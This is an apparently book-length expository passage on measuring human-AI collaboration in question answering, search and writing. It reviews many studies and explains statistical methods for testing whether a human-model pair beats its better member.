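These results look better than *ChatBench*'s for GPT-4o, but the tasks are so different that the improvement may not come from newer models. Models make more errors on difficult questions, so a person has more to correct. In Hua and colleagues' transcripts from July 2026, recent models still accept a misleading opening too readily. The gap seems small when people are given a complete question and the model is far from perfect. There is no good evidence yet that the gap has narrowed when members of the public ask about their own medical problems.

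Rerunning *ChatBench* with a model from late 2026 would help mainly by showing how many right answers get lost in conversation, because GPT-4o already left almost no room for improvement in physics and elementary maths.

### Finding where a conversation failed

An evaluator can locate most failures by running five conditions on the same questions, with people assigned at random:

1. People answer alone.
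2. The model answers the full question in free text, many times.
3. People answer with the model, some after giving their own answer and some directly.
4. The model answers the messages that users actually sent, several times, with no further help.
5. A new group of people sees the model's reply to the full question and then answers.

Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 questions right when it has the full text. Of the 90 conversations about those questions, 65 contain the right answer, and users submit it in 58. So the right answer never appears in 25 conversations, and in 7 others it appears but the user doesn't submit it. The fourth condition, which gives the model the same messages again, helps explain the 25. If the model usually succeeds on these reruns, the original reply was unlucky. If it keeps failing, someone who knows the subject should read the messages and look for missing facts.

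| What the evaluator finds | Where the answer was lost |
|---|---|
| The model fails even with the full question | The model's own ability |
| The user's messages lack a necessary fact | The question, and also the reply if the model should have asked for it |
| The messages are sufficient, but the reply is wrong or unclear | The reply |
| The reply contains the right answer, but the user submits another | The use of the reply |

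The fifth condition tests the last row separately. If people do badly even when given a good reply, better prompting won't solve the problem.

This analysis requires the whole conversation. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared a model's answers to 180 full, real conversations with its answers to the last message of each. In about 45% of cases, the difference could have changed what the user did next. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs of the model, which is another reason to repeat each condition.

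The log should also include the exact model version, the time of each message, the person's first answer and confidence, and their earlier experience with chatbots. Hua and colleagues note that the name "chat-latest" can refer to different models over time, so the name alone isn't enough to repeat the test. The log should include the correct answer too. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a reanalysis of *ChatBench*, recovered the answer key from workers who had answered correctly while working alone, and had to drop two questions that nobody had answered correctly.

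Finally, some of the model's replies need to be wrong so that the evaluator can see how people respond to errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with a model that gave incorrect answers and citations on some of them. The invitation didn't mention this. The model improved the physicians' accuracy overall, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

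## Searching for answers together

When a document contains the answer, neither the person nor the model needs to know it in advance, but one of them has to find it. That means choosing a query, judging the results, giving up on searches that lead nowhere, and checking the answer. A person may be better than a model at some of these steps and worse at others.

### Trivia players with a search engine

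*Cheater's Bowl* (He, Mao and Boyd-Graber, 2022) compared people with search programs at a time when people were clearly better. The researchers turned looking up trivia answers into a game. Over a week, 31 trivia players searched Wikipedia and submitted 2,545 answers to Quizbowl questions, 56% of them correct. IRRR, a search program from 2021, got 44% right. The researchers had kept only the two hardest clues of each question and removed questions that an existing program could answer, which favoured people somewhat.

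For one question, a player had to name the home country of a 15-year-old religious leader who spoke at an event called Millennium '73. The player searched for "Millennium '73" and read that the speaker was Prem Rawat, then searched for that name, read that Rawat's father was an Indian guru, and answered India.

The players' queries averaged 2.67 words, compared with 7.03 for an older program called GOLDEN and 12.76 for IRRR. Players picked out the most distinctive term, often a name, while IRRR kept most of the question. In 16.3% of their queries, players also used words found in neither the question nor the pages they had read. For example, some added "chemist" when looking for a person in a chemistry question. The programs could only copy words from the question or from pages they had retrieved.

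Players were also better at abandoning a search that wasn't working. For a question about a country once ruled by renegade soldiers called *dahije*, who massacred an elite called *knez*, one player searched for "knez" and then "Knyaz". Both are common Slavic titles, so the results didn't help. The player then started again with "dahije" and found Serbia. IRRR, which couldn't start again, had trouble finding a president who had seized power in 1930 (Getúlio Vargas of Brazil). It retrieved a page about the Nigerian president Olusegun Obasanjo, added his name to its next query, and moved further from the answer.

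To check an answer, players often searched for it and looked at whether the page fitted the question.

He and colleagues then let IRRR continue from the players' searches. Starting from a player's first query raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 50.5%. On harder questions, where it also received two pages from the player's search, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 38.0%. Better searching doesn't explain all of this gain, because a few queries already contained the answer or a strong hint, and the pages could include the one where the player had found the answer.

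### What today's agents can do

Search agents built on language models now have most of these advantages. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that commercial chatbots turn long prompts into much shorter queries. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek send several queries at once, while Claude sends one at a time over more rounds.

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.4 million search requests and found that 54% of the new words in agents' queries had appeared in pages already retrieved. Some of the other 46% may have come from the user's original question, so the 46% figure doesn't show how often agents draw on their own knowledge.

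The most direct comparison comes from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), in which people and agents used the same keyword search engine to answer 500 questions about 800 PDF documents. People and the best agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%, but people solved 54 questions that the agent missed, and the agent solved 53 that people missed. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised the score to about 93%. The researchers had reserved a fifth of the test for questions that models of the time couldn't solve, which probably inflates the number that only people got right.

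People wrote slightly better first queries than Gemini, finding the right document about 80% of the time compared with 70%. The gap in answers was much larger. After one query, people had answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 12% for Gemini. Since their first queries were almost equally good, Gemini probably often kept searching when it already had the right document.

The best agents recovered from a failed query about as well as people did. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on to find the right document more than 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 Nano, a much weaker model, did so 12% of the time and barely reworded its queries.

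People no longer had an advantage in reading the results, either. They failed to find the right document on 2.2% of questions, and on 9.4% they found it but still answered incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find it on 4.0% and answered incorrectly after finding it on 8.6%. In one human error, a person asked which trousers a dress code did not allow listed the ones it allowed.

Search agents are still poor at stopping when they should. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 830 hard questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Depending on the agent, 78% to 94% of searches found no new relevant document. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with a median of 33. The extra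 searches probably didn't cause the errors, since an agent that hasn't found the answer has reason to keep searching. But 5% of gpt-oss-120b's queries were nearly identical to the one before. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) also found that agents often return to earlier queries, probably because they are stuck in a loop.

Language models can also commit to a wrong idea. One question described a state that borders a region of a neighbouring country and asked for its official bird. GLM 5.1 settled on Uttarakhand in India and explained away the clues that didn't fit. Kimi K2.6 tried one US state after another and reached the right answer, Idaho's mountain bluebird, with almost the same number of searches. Liu and colleagues didn't test people on these questions, so we can't tell whether a person would have caught the mistake.

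### Explanations or sources

If an agent does the searching, the person's main job is to check the result, by reading either the model's explanation or the sources behind it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared these two methods using 200 claims from FM2, a fact-checking dataset of claims that people wrote to fool others.

Eighty online workers each judged 20 claims. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. A fifth group saw two opposing explanations, because the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to argue that the claim was true and then that it was false. The table divides the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation reached the right verdict, including for people who never saw it:

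| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, people scored 59% without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. They took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people scored 14 points lower than they did without help. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people with explanations scored 15 points higher than people alone (augmentation) but 4 points lower than the model alone (negative synergy).

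Showing people opposing explanations reduced over-reliance, but it also made them reject many correct verdicts. GPT-3.5 could argue persuasively for a false claim. For example, one claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation stated this ranking as fact, and some people believed it, even though the opposing explanation correctly put him fifth.

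People who saw both passages and an explanation took slightly longer than people who saw only passages, and they still did worse when the explanation was wrong (43% against 54%). That difference is uncertain with only 16 people per group, but it fits the later finding by Jain and colleagues that raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw evidence without a verdict.

### AI search and ordinary search

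Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, ran an early randomised comparison. Ninety online workers chose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On routine pairs, accuracy was similar (95% with AI and 92% with ordinary search). On a pair chosen because GPT-3.5 tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, accuracy was 47% with AI and 93% with ordinary search.

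In a second experiment, highlighting the model's low-confidence figures in red raised accuracy on a similar trap from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when high-confidence figures were also highlighted in green. The warning led more people to ask again. But the researchers had supplied the tool with correct figures for every query after the first, so asking again helped more than it would with an ordinary model, which might repeat its mistake.

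Newer experiments also find large losses in accuracy when the AI is wrong. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos. Helpful AI answers raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points and cut the time taken by up to 25%. False but plausible answers lowered accuracy by 29 points for short videos and 33 for long ones. People's confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in all conditions, so they mostly didn't notice the errors.

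Teaching people to check answers can be hard. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 261 people to research a medical question with ordinary search results, with an added AI summary, or with the summary and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources. The summary gave a wrong answer if someone asked the medical question directly. The coach didn't significantly improve accuracy or make people search more, partly because chatting left them less time to read the results.

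AI search isn't always faster, either. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people chose an event to attend using filters, an AI chat or both. Those with only the chat searched longer and were less satisfied. They valued their chosen event at an average of $24.97, compared with $27.93 for people with filters and $30.44 for people with both. This is probably because people can recognise an appealing event in a list more easily than they can describe one in advance. In the car task, a formula determined the best choice, so people didn't have to describe their tastes.

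### Looking things up in a flight manual

People and a search assistant can do better together than the assistant does alone when both can consult the source. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, 112 people without flying expertise answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, such as what a pilot should do when a door opens in flight. They could read the manual, ask an assistant that retrieved passages from it, or both.

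The pairs beat the assistant alone at all three model sizes, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Many people began by pasting in the question, which is also how the researchers tested the assistant alone. When this failed, people split the question into parts or found a relevant passage themselves and gave it to the assistant.

People reported using only the assistant for 66% of answers, both the assistant and the manual for 25%, and only the manual for 7%, so they consulted the manual for about a third of answers. The chat window showed the passages each reply was based on, so people could check an answer without opening the manual.

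The study doesn't establish synergy, because it had no comparison group that worked without the assistant. A patient reader working alone might have done as well as the pair. The pair also missed some mistakes. One question asked how long a plane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, and people often didn't notice that turning around takes only half a circle.

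### Scoring a search

A complete comparison would randomly assign people to ordinary or AI search and run the agent alone on the same questions and documents. None of these experiments did all of this. Si and colleagues came closest, but a program chose the passages for their participants, who did not search for themselves.

Accuracy alone can badly misrepresent how well people catch errors. On Spatharioti and colleagues' trap question, 47% of participants answered correctly, but nobody caught an error by the tool. The 24 who answered correctly had been given correct figures, usually because they worded the query differently or asked for one measurement at a time. The other 27 got a wrong answer and accepted it. To measure *errors caught*, an evaluator has to record what the tool told each person, then count how often the final answer was right after the tool was wrong. The evaluator should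 also count how often people rejected a right answer.

If the evaluator plants errors in the tool's replies, the average score depends on how many there are. A fairer estimate weights the two cases by the tool's real error rate, *e*:

Expected accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the tool is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong

Based on the figures from Si and colleagues, people would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% accurate with passages if the model were wrong 5% of the time. If it were wrong 40% of the time, they would be 66% and 69% accurate. Explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages when the model's error rate is below about 30%, and higher accuracy than opposing explanations when it is below 40%. The case for showing both sides is therefore weaker when the model is more accurate. This assumes that people remain equally alert, though they may check less when errors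 are rare.

Counting *sources checked* is harder than counting clicks. In a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits. Many of those searches may not have needed checking. But *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that citations in AI search and research tools were accurate only 40% to 80% of the time, so a link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) separates hovering over a source from opening it. A better measure would also record whether the person reached the passage that settles the question, and whether they checked more often when the tool was wrong. Someone who opens sources equally often whether the tool is right or wrong is checking by habit, which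 can still catch errors but takes more time.

These records also show what to fix. Liu and colleagues separate cases where the agent never found a document containing the answer from cases where it found one but still answered incorrectly. People's failures can be separated the same way. Better queries would help with the first problem, and more careful reading with the second.

*Time* should include checking and is worth comparing with accuracy on each question. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people took a median of two minutes per question. They got 86% right when they answered in under a minute and 68% when they took over ten minutes.

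The researchers summarise this relationship with the Kuiper statistic. They sort the questions from fewest search steps to most, then add each result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average accuracy to a running total. The statistic is the gap between the highest and lowest values of that total. Suppose a searcher gets six of ten questions right. Each right answer adds 0.4 and each wrong one subtracts 0.6. If the six right answers came from the six shortest searches, the total climbs to 2.4 and falls back to 0, so the statistic is 2.4. If right and wrong answers are mixed throughout, it might be about 1.

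People scored 14.6, Gemini 3 Pro 25.8 and GPT-5 Mini 73.2. Someone with 82% accuracy on 500 questions would score roughly 10 by chance alone, so people were almost as reliable after a long search as after a short one. The researchers treat a high score as a fault because it means the agent spends the most effort on questions it gets wrong, but it could also be useful to a human partner. If an agent's long searches usually end in a wrong answer, the person can let it handle the short ones and take over once it passes a set number of steps.

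## Writing together

Two good press releases can describe the same product differently, so an evaluator can't count right and wrong answers, and opportunity and risk no longer have exact meanings. The solo baselines still make sense, as long as the evaluator scores the person's, the model's and the pair's texts in the same way.

### Scoring a text

Researchers usually ask judges to assess each text without knowing who wrote it. Judges often disagree, so each text needs several. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), three professionals graded every text from 1 to 7, and two graders' scores for the same text correlated at only 0.44. At that level of agreement, the average of three graders' scores would correlate at about 0.70 with the average of three other graders' scores.

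Noisy grades also inflate the nearest equivalent of oracle accuracy. Suppose a person and a model each write a draft, and the evaluator keeps whichever one the graders preferred. The kept drafts will score above both writers' averages even if all the drafts are equally good, because the evaluator has selected the ones whose grades happened to be high. To avoid this, new graders would have to score the chosen drafts.

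Expert and lay judges can also reach opposite verdicts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers from graduate writing programmes with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. When the models were given only instructions, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62%. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing in both cases.

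Experts who don't know who wrote a text may still recognise a chatbot's style and mark the text down for it, and it is hard to say whether that is prejudice or good taste. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, therefore tested whether judgements of quality depended on how detectable the AI was. The expert judges were also the competing writers, although nobody judged their own work.

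Either kind of judge may miss a false statement. Noy and Zhang didn't check facts, because their tasks didn't call for precise accuracy and thorough checking would have exceeded their budget. A fluent press release with the wrong launch date could therefore have earned a 6. To measure accuracy, an evaluator can list the checkable claims in each text and report the share that are false as a separate score. The time writers spend checking facts should count toward the total writing time. Noy told MIT Economics, in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, that the need to check facts and write prompts would reduce the time savings in real work.

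### Professional writing with early chatbots

Noy and Zhang ran their experiment in early 2023 with GPT-3.5. The 453 participants were professionals such as marketers, grant writers and managers, and each wrote two short texts typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the two texts, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and the other half for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups had the same interruption.

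On the second text, people with access to ChatGPT finished 11 minutes sooner than the comparison group, which took 27 minutes on average. Their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger, since a fifth of the people with access didn't use it and 10% to 20% of the comparison group did.

People who used ChatGPT added little to its drafts that the graders could detect. A third of the people with access reported submitting its first output unedited. Those who reported editing it were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and longer editing didn't bring higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders score raw ChatGPT output, and people who used ChatGPT scored no better than the raw output. The experiment therefore found clear augmentation but no synergy in quality. The graders weren't checking facts, so if people corrected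 factual errors, it wouldn't have raised their grades.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first circulated in 2023) reports a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's range, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. On a business problem that the researchers chose to be outside its range, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer.

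That loss was easy to see because the problem had a correct answer. In ordinary consulting, a well-written report with a bad recommendation might get a good grade. The boundary has also moved since 2023, so a model from late 2026 could easily handle a problem that was outside GPT-4's range.

### Better stories, less variety

A set of texts can improve on average while becoming more alike. Suppose four people each write a story alone and another with the same AI assistant:

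| Writer | Plot without AI | Rating | Plot with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A lost dog | 3 | A map in an attic | 5 |
| Ben | A school election | 4 | A map in an attic | 5 |
| Chloe | A power cut | 4 | A map in an attic | 4 |
| Dev | A chess rivalry | 5 | A chess rivalry | 6 |

With AI, the average rating rises from 4 to 5. Four stories make six pairs, and the plots differ in all six pairs without AI but in only three with it, so variety by this measure falls by half. A reader who sees just one of the attic stories may still find it original.

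Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this pattern with GPT-4 in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. A third worked alone, a third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories.

Access to five AI ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, defined as suitability for the audience and for publication, by 9.0%. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were more similar to the average of the others in their group, by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. That shift is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range covered by the stories written without AI.

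Similarity scores of this kind are calculated from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The scores can't be compared across studies, because researchers use different embedding programs and formulas. They also change when a writer rewords a story without altering the plot, so an evaluator should read some of the stories too.

How much variety people lose depends partly on how they use the AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten different AI personas produce 300 plots. It argues that the loss may come from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) is consistent with this. When all users shared one AI agent, the quality of each person's work rose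 and effort fell, but variety declined as more people adopted the agent. More varied agents and finer-grained interaction helped preserve variety.

### Weaker and stronger writers

Weaker writers gained most in all three early experiments. Among Noy and Zhang's participants, those with low grades on the first text gained one or two points and saved about 10 minutes. Those with high grades saved about as much time but didn't improve. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment, consultants who started below average improved by 43%, and those who started above average improved by 17%.

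Doshi and Hauser first measured writers' creativity by asking them for ten words as different from each other as possible. When writers had access to five AI ideas, the novelty ratings of the least creative rose by 10.7%, while those of the most creative hardly changed.

Some of these gains could have occurred without AI, because people who do badly on a first text through bad luck tend to do better on the next. Noy and Zhang's comparison group, which didn't use ChatGPT, shows how much of this to expect. Its grades on the two texts correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.14 for the group given ChatGPT, so the tool did narrow the gap. The likely reason is that if most people submit lightly edited ChatGPT output, they will get roughly ChatGPT's grade, whatever their own ability.

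Stronger writers can lose out if the AI takes over the ideas. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on the next. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of working on the second day:

- *Human Confirmation*: ChatGPT did everything, and the student could only accept or reject the results.
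- *Human Creativity*: the student came up with the idea and outline alone, then ChatGPT drafted and edited.
- *Copilot*: the two worked together throughout.

Students who had written well alone did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other two arrangements. All the students used AI on the second day, so luck or practice, rather than AI, could explain the weaker writers' improvement.

The stronger writers in these samples were mostly just better than their peers, so none of these studies compares novices with professional authors. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited trained writers, but had them compete with the models rather than work with them.

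None of these experiments took the tool away afterwards to see whether people had become better or worse writers. Noy and Zhang followed their participants for two months, but asked only about their use of ChatGPT. By then, 42% of those given access to it in the experiment had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. To measure lasting skill, researchers could give everyone a later task without AI and compare people who had practised with it against people who had practised for just as long without it.

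### Who wrote what

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed record of people writing with a language model. In 1,445 sessions, 63 online workers wrote stories and essays in an editor connected to GPT-3, a model from 2020. Writers could press the tab key to see five suggested continuations, which they could accept, edit or dismiss. The editor logged every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and request for suggestions, so anyone can replay a session.

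The average text was 418 words long, and 72.6% of it came from the writer. That percentage doesn't show how much GPT-3's suggestions influenced what the writer wrote. In one story, about a shapeshifter pursuing a woman, GPT-3 introduced an asthma specialist called Dr. John. The writer wrote most of the words after that suggestion, but built the plot around Dr. John, with the shapeshifter taking a job at the medical centre to stand in for him during his vacation.

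To trace such ideas, Lee and colleagues looked for names that first appeared in an accepted suggestion. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions contained a new name, and writers later reused 20% of these. The method misses ideas that don't involve a name and inspiration from suggestions the writer dismissed.

They also calculated how evenly the writer and GPT-3 shared the turns, which they call *equality*:

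Equality = 1 − |writer's turns − model's turns| ÷ (writer's turns + model's turns)

If someone types 30 passages and accepts 10 suggestions, the score is 1 − 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The score counts a typed comma and a typed paragraph as one turn each, so it measures how evenly the person and the model split the turns rather than the value of the work.

Word counts can understate the person's contribution just as badly. Suppose a model drafts a 300-word press release, and the writer rejects it because it leads with the wrong product. The writer suggests opening with a customer's story, the model writes another 300 words, and the writer changes the launch date from May to March. By word count, the writer contributed only one word of the final text. The idea for the opening is recorded in the prompt, the rejected draft is only in the log, and the date correction shows up when the two versions are compared.

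Counting edits has a similar weakness. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) judges AI-written scientific text by how much a human co-writer changes it. A co-writer may make few changes because the text is good, or because they want to finish quickly. Noy and Zhang's participants wanted to finish quickly, and they also edited lightly.

Even a perfect log can't show what the text would have been like without a given contribution. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the work with another person or a model in the same role.

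### What a person adds to the model alone

Many writing studies don't test the model writing alone. Doshi and Hauser never had GPT-4 write whole stories for the same judges, so their experiment shows augmentation but can't show synergy. *CoWriter* (2026) compared two co-writing tools and found that writers considered documents more their own when the tool guided them through a structured writing process. Outside readers rated these documents at least as good as the others. Because the comparison was only between co-writing tools, this result shows neither augmentation nor synergy.

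Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision. Each story passed along a chain of contributors, with a different one at each step. Some chains were all people, some were all separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo, and in the mixed chains people took one role and the model did the rest. Four lay judges rated each story's creativity from 1 to 7. The researchers measured a story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to others written from the same prompt.

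The all-AI stories scored 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity, and the all-human ones 4.35 and 0.53. Two all-AI chains even produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Replacing the model with people in one role had these effects on the final story:

| People's role | Diversity | Creativity compared with all-AI stories |
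|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 | No reliable difference |
| Drafting | 0.28 | No reliable difference |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | No reliable difference |
| Revising | 0.40 | No reliable difference |

(The paper's text attributes the 0.40 to reviewing, but its other results show that it belongs to revising.)

So people made the stories more varied, but not detectably more creative than those the model wrote alone. Average creativity was highest when people reviewed, at 5.33, and lowest when they revised, at 4.54. With only 22 to 24 complete chains per condition, the study could have missed even fairly large differences. People who reviewed hardly affected the variety of the stories, apparently because the model used little of their advice. Human plans had a more lasting effect because the model kept most of their elements, though it reworded and elaborated on them.

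Li and colleagues recommend planning as the best balance between creativity and variety. Their calculation ranks only the four mixed arrangements, not the all-AI or all-human chains, so it can help decide where to include a person but not whether to include one. The all-human chains may also understate what people can do, because they passed a story between strangers who each had at most 20 minutes. A single author with a clear idea might have done better.

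Participants who secretly used AI could also have spoiled the human baseline. Li and colleagues banned AI tools, blocked pasting and recorded typing, but still had to discard 40 of 467 stories. Several supposedly independent participants had submitted the same off-topic story about a dragon and a world without pain.

Hosanagar and Ahn's Human Confirmation condition comes close to testing the model alone, although students still wrote the prompts and could reject drafts. The change in overall quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points higher under Copilot than under Human Confirmation, on a 7-point scale. It was 0.27 points higher under Human Creativity than under Human Confirmation, but that difference could be due to chance. The stories were also less alike when people supplied the ideas. Average similarity was 0.78 under Human Confirmation, 0.74 under Copilot and 0.71 under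 Human Creativity, compared with 0.65 for stories that students had written alone. This is the best sign in these studies that a person's ideas can improve quality as well as variety. But the study, published in November 2026, used a model from the ChatGPT 3.5 generation, and a newer model might need less help with a plot.

Groups that mix people and AI can produce more varied stories than groups of people alone. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, of AI agents and of both as they produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network began with the most creative and diverse stories, but its diversity declined. The mixed network began about as diverse as the human one and finished as the most diverse of the three. In Li and colleagues' short chains, by contrast, the all-human stories stayed the most varied. The number of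 rounds may explain the difference, and a study that measured variety only once could have favoured either side, depending on when it did so.

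## Judging whether a pairing beat its better member

Suppose that in an experiment the person scores 66%, the model 70% and the pair 72%. The pair's 2-point lead over the model could come from luck, from the extra time the pair took, or from having two opinions instead of one. Ruling these out requires more comparison groups and a suitable statistical test.

### The comparisons to report

| Compare the pair with | To find out |
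|---|---|
| The person alone | Whether the model helps the person (augmentation) |
| The model alone | Whether the person adds anything to the model |
| The better of the two | Whether there is synergy |
| Two people | Whether the model is a better partner than a colleague |
| Two models | Whether the person is a better partner than another model |

Many studies leave out the last two, although a second opinion of any kind can help, as it did for pairs of physicians.

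A fair comparison also needs equal time and cost. If the pair spends five minutes on each question and the person alone spends three, some people should work alone for five minutes. At $30 an hour, five minutes of a person's time costs $2.50, which would buy 50 more answers from the model if each costs 5 cents. At equal cost, the pair should therefore be compared with the model's most common answer out of about 50.

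It also helps to report how much the pair could have gained. Hemmer and colleagues separate a team's potential for improvement from the improvement it achieves. A gain of 2 points is a better result when the pair could have gained only 3 than when it could have gained 15.

### Testing the difference

The pair and the model answer the same questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong can show which is more accurate. Suppose the pair gets 720 of 1,000 right and the model gets 700. If the pair corrected 40 of the model's errors and introduced 20 new ones, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If it corrected 200 and introduced 180, the gain is still 20 questions, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

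This paired comparison is called McNemar's test. A test that treats the two scores as coming from different questions gives a p-value of about a third in both cases, so it misses the first result. In the earlier 100-question example, the pair corrected 4 of the model's errors and introduced 6. The measured synergy of minus 2 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the true synergy could easily be positive.

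That test suits one pair and one model. When many people answer the same questions, their answers aren't independent, and the result depends on which people and which questions the evaluator happened to sample. If everyone answers every question, the uncertainty in the pair's average lead over the model is roughly

Variance = (variance between people ÷ people) + (variance between questions ÷ questions) + (remaining variance ÷ (people × questions))

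The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. Suppose the lead varies by 10 points from person to person and by 30 from question to question, with 40 points of remaining noise:

| People | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 3.2 points |

Recruiting 900 more people hardly reduces the error, while adding 80 questions halves it. An evaluator can estimate how much variance comes from people and how much from questions with a mixed-effects model that has a separate term for each. The evaluator can also redraw both people and questions at random from the data many times and see how much the result changes.

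### Choosing the baseline in advance

Evaluators usually identify the better member of a pair from the same data they use to measure synergy, which biases the comparison against the pair. Suppose a person and a model would each get 70% in the long run. On 100 questions, each score will typically be off by about 4.6 points, and the higher of the two will average 72.6% if their errors are unrelated. A pair whose long-run accuracy is also 70% will therefore look 2.6 points worse than its better member, on average. The bias disappears when one partner is clearly stronger.

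Choosing the best of several pairings afterwards has the opposite effect. Suppose an evaluator tries ten routers or interfaces, none of which is really better than the model, and measures each one's lead with a standard error of 2 points. The best of the ten will seem about 3 points ahead. (Shi and colleagues' routers had this advantage, which makes their negative result more convincing.)

The evaluator can correct for both biases by choosing the baseline and the router on one set of questions and testing them on another. Alternatively, the evaluator can require the pair to beat the person and the model in two separate tests, and then does not need to decide which of the two is better.

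### Hedges' g

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as accuracy, minutes and grades. To combine them, reviewers often use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)) × (pair's average − baseline's average) ÷ standard deviation

N is the total number of participants in the two groups. The first term corrects for a tendency to overestimate effects in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

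A value of g can't be converted into percentage points without knowing the standard deviation of the scores. For example, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone averaged 82% accuracy, and those who also saw an AI's verdict and confidence averaged 89%. With about 100 people per group and a combined standard deviation of 7.3 points, g is 0.96. If scores had varied twice as much from person to person, the same 7-point difference would have given a g of 0.48.

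### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have pooled this literature twice. Their 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. For the second, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments with generative AI, extracts the results and updates the averages. The figures below are from 26 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

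| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Based on | 370 effect sizes, 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes, 451 experiments |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
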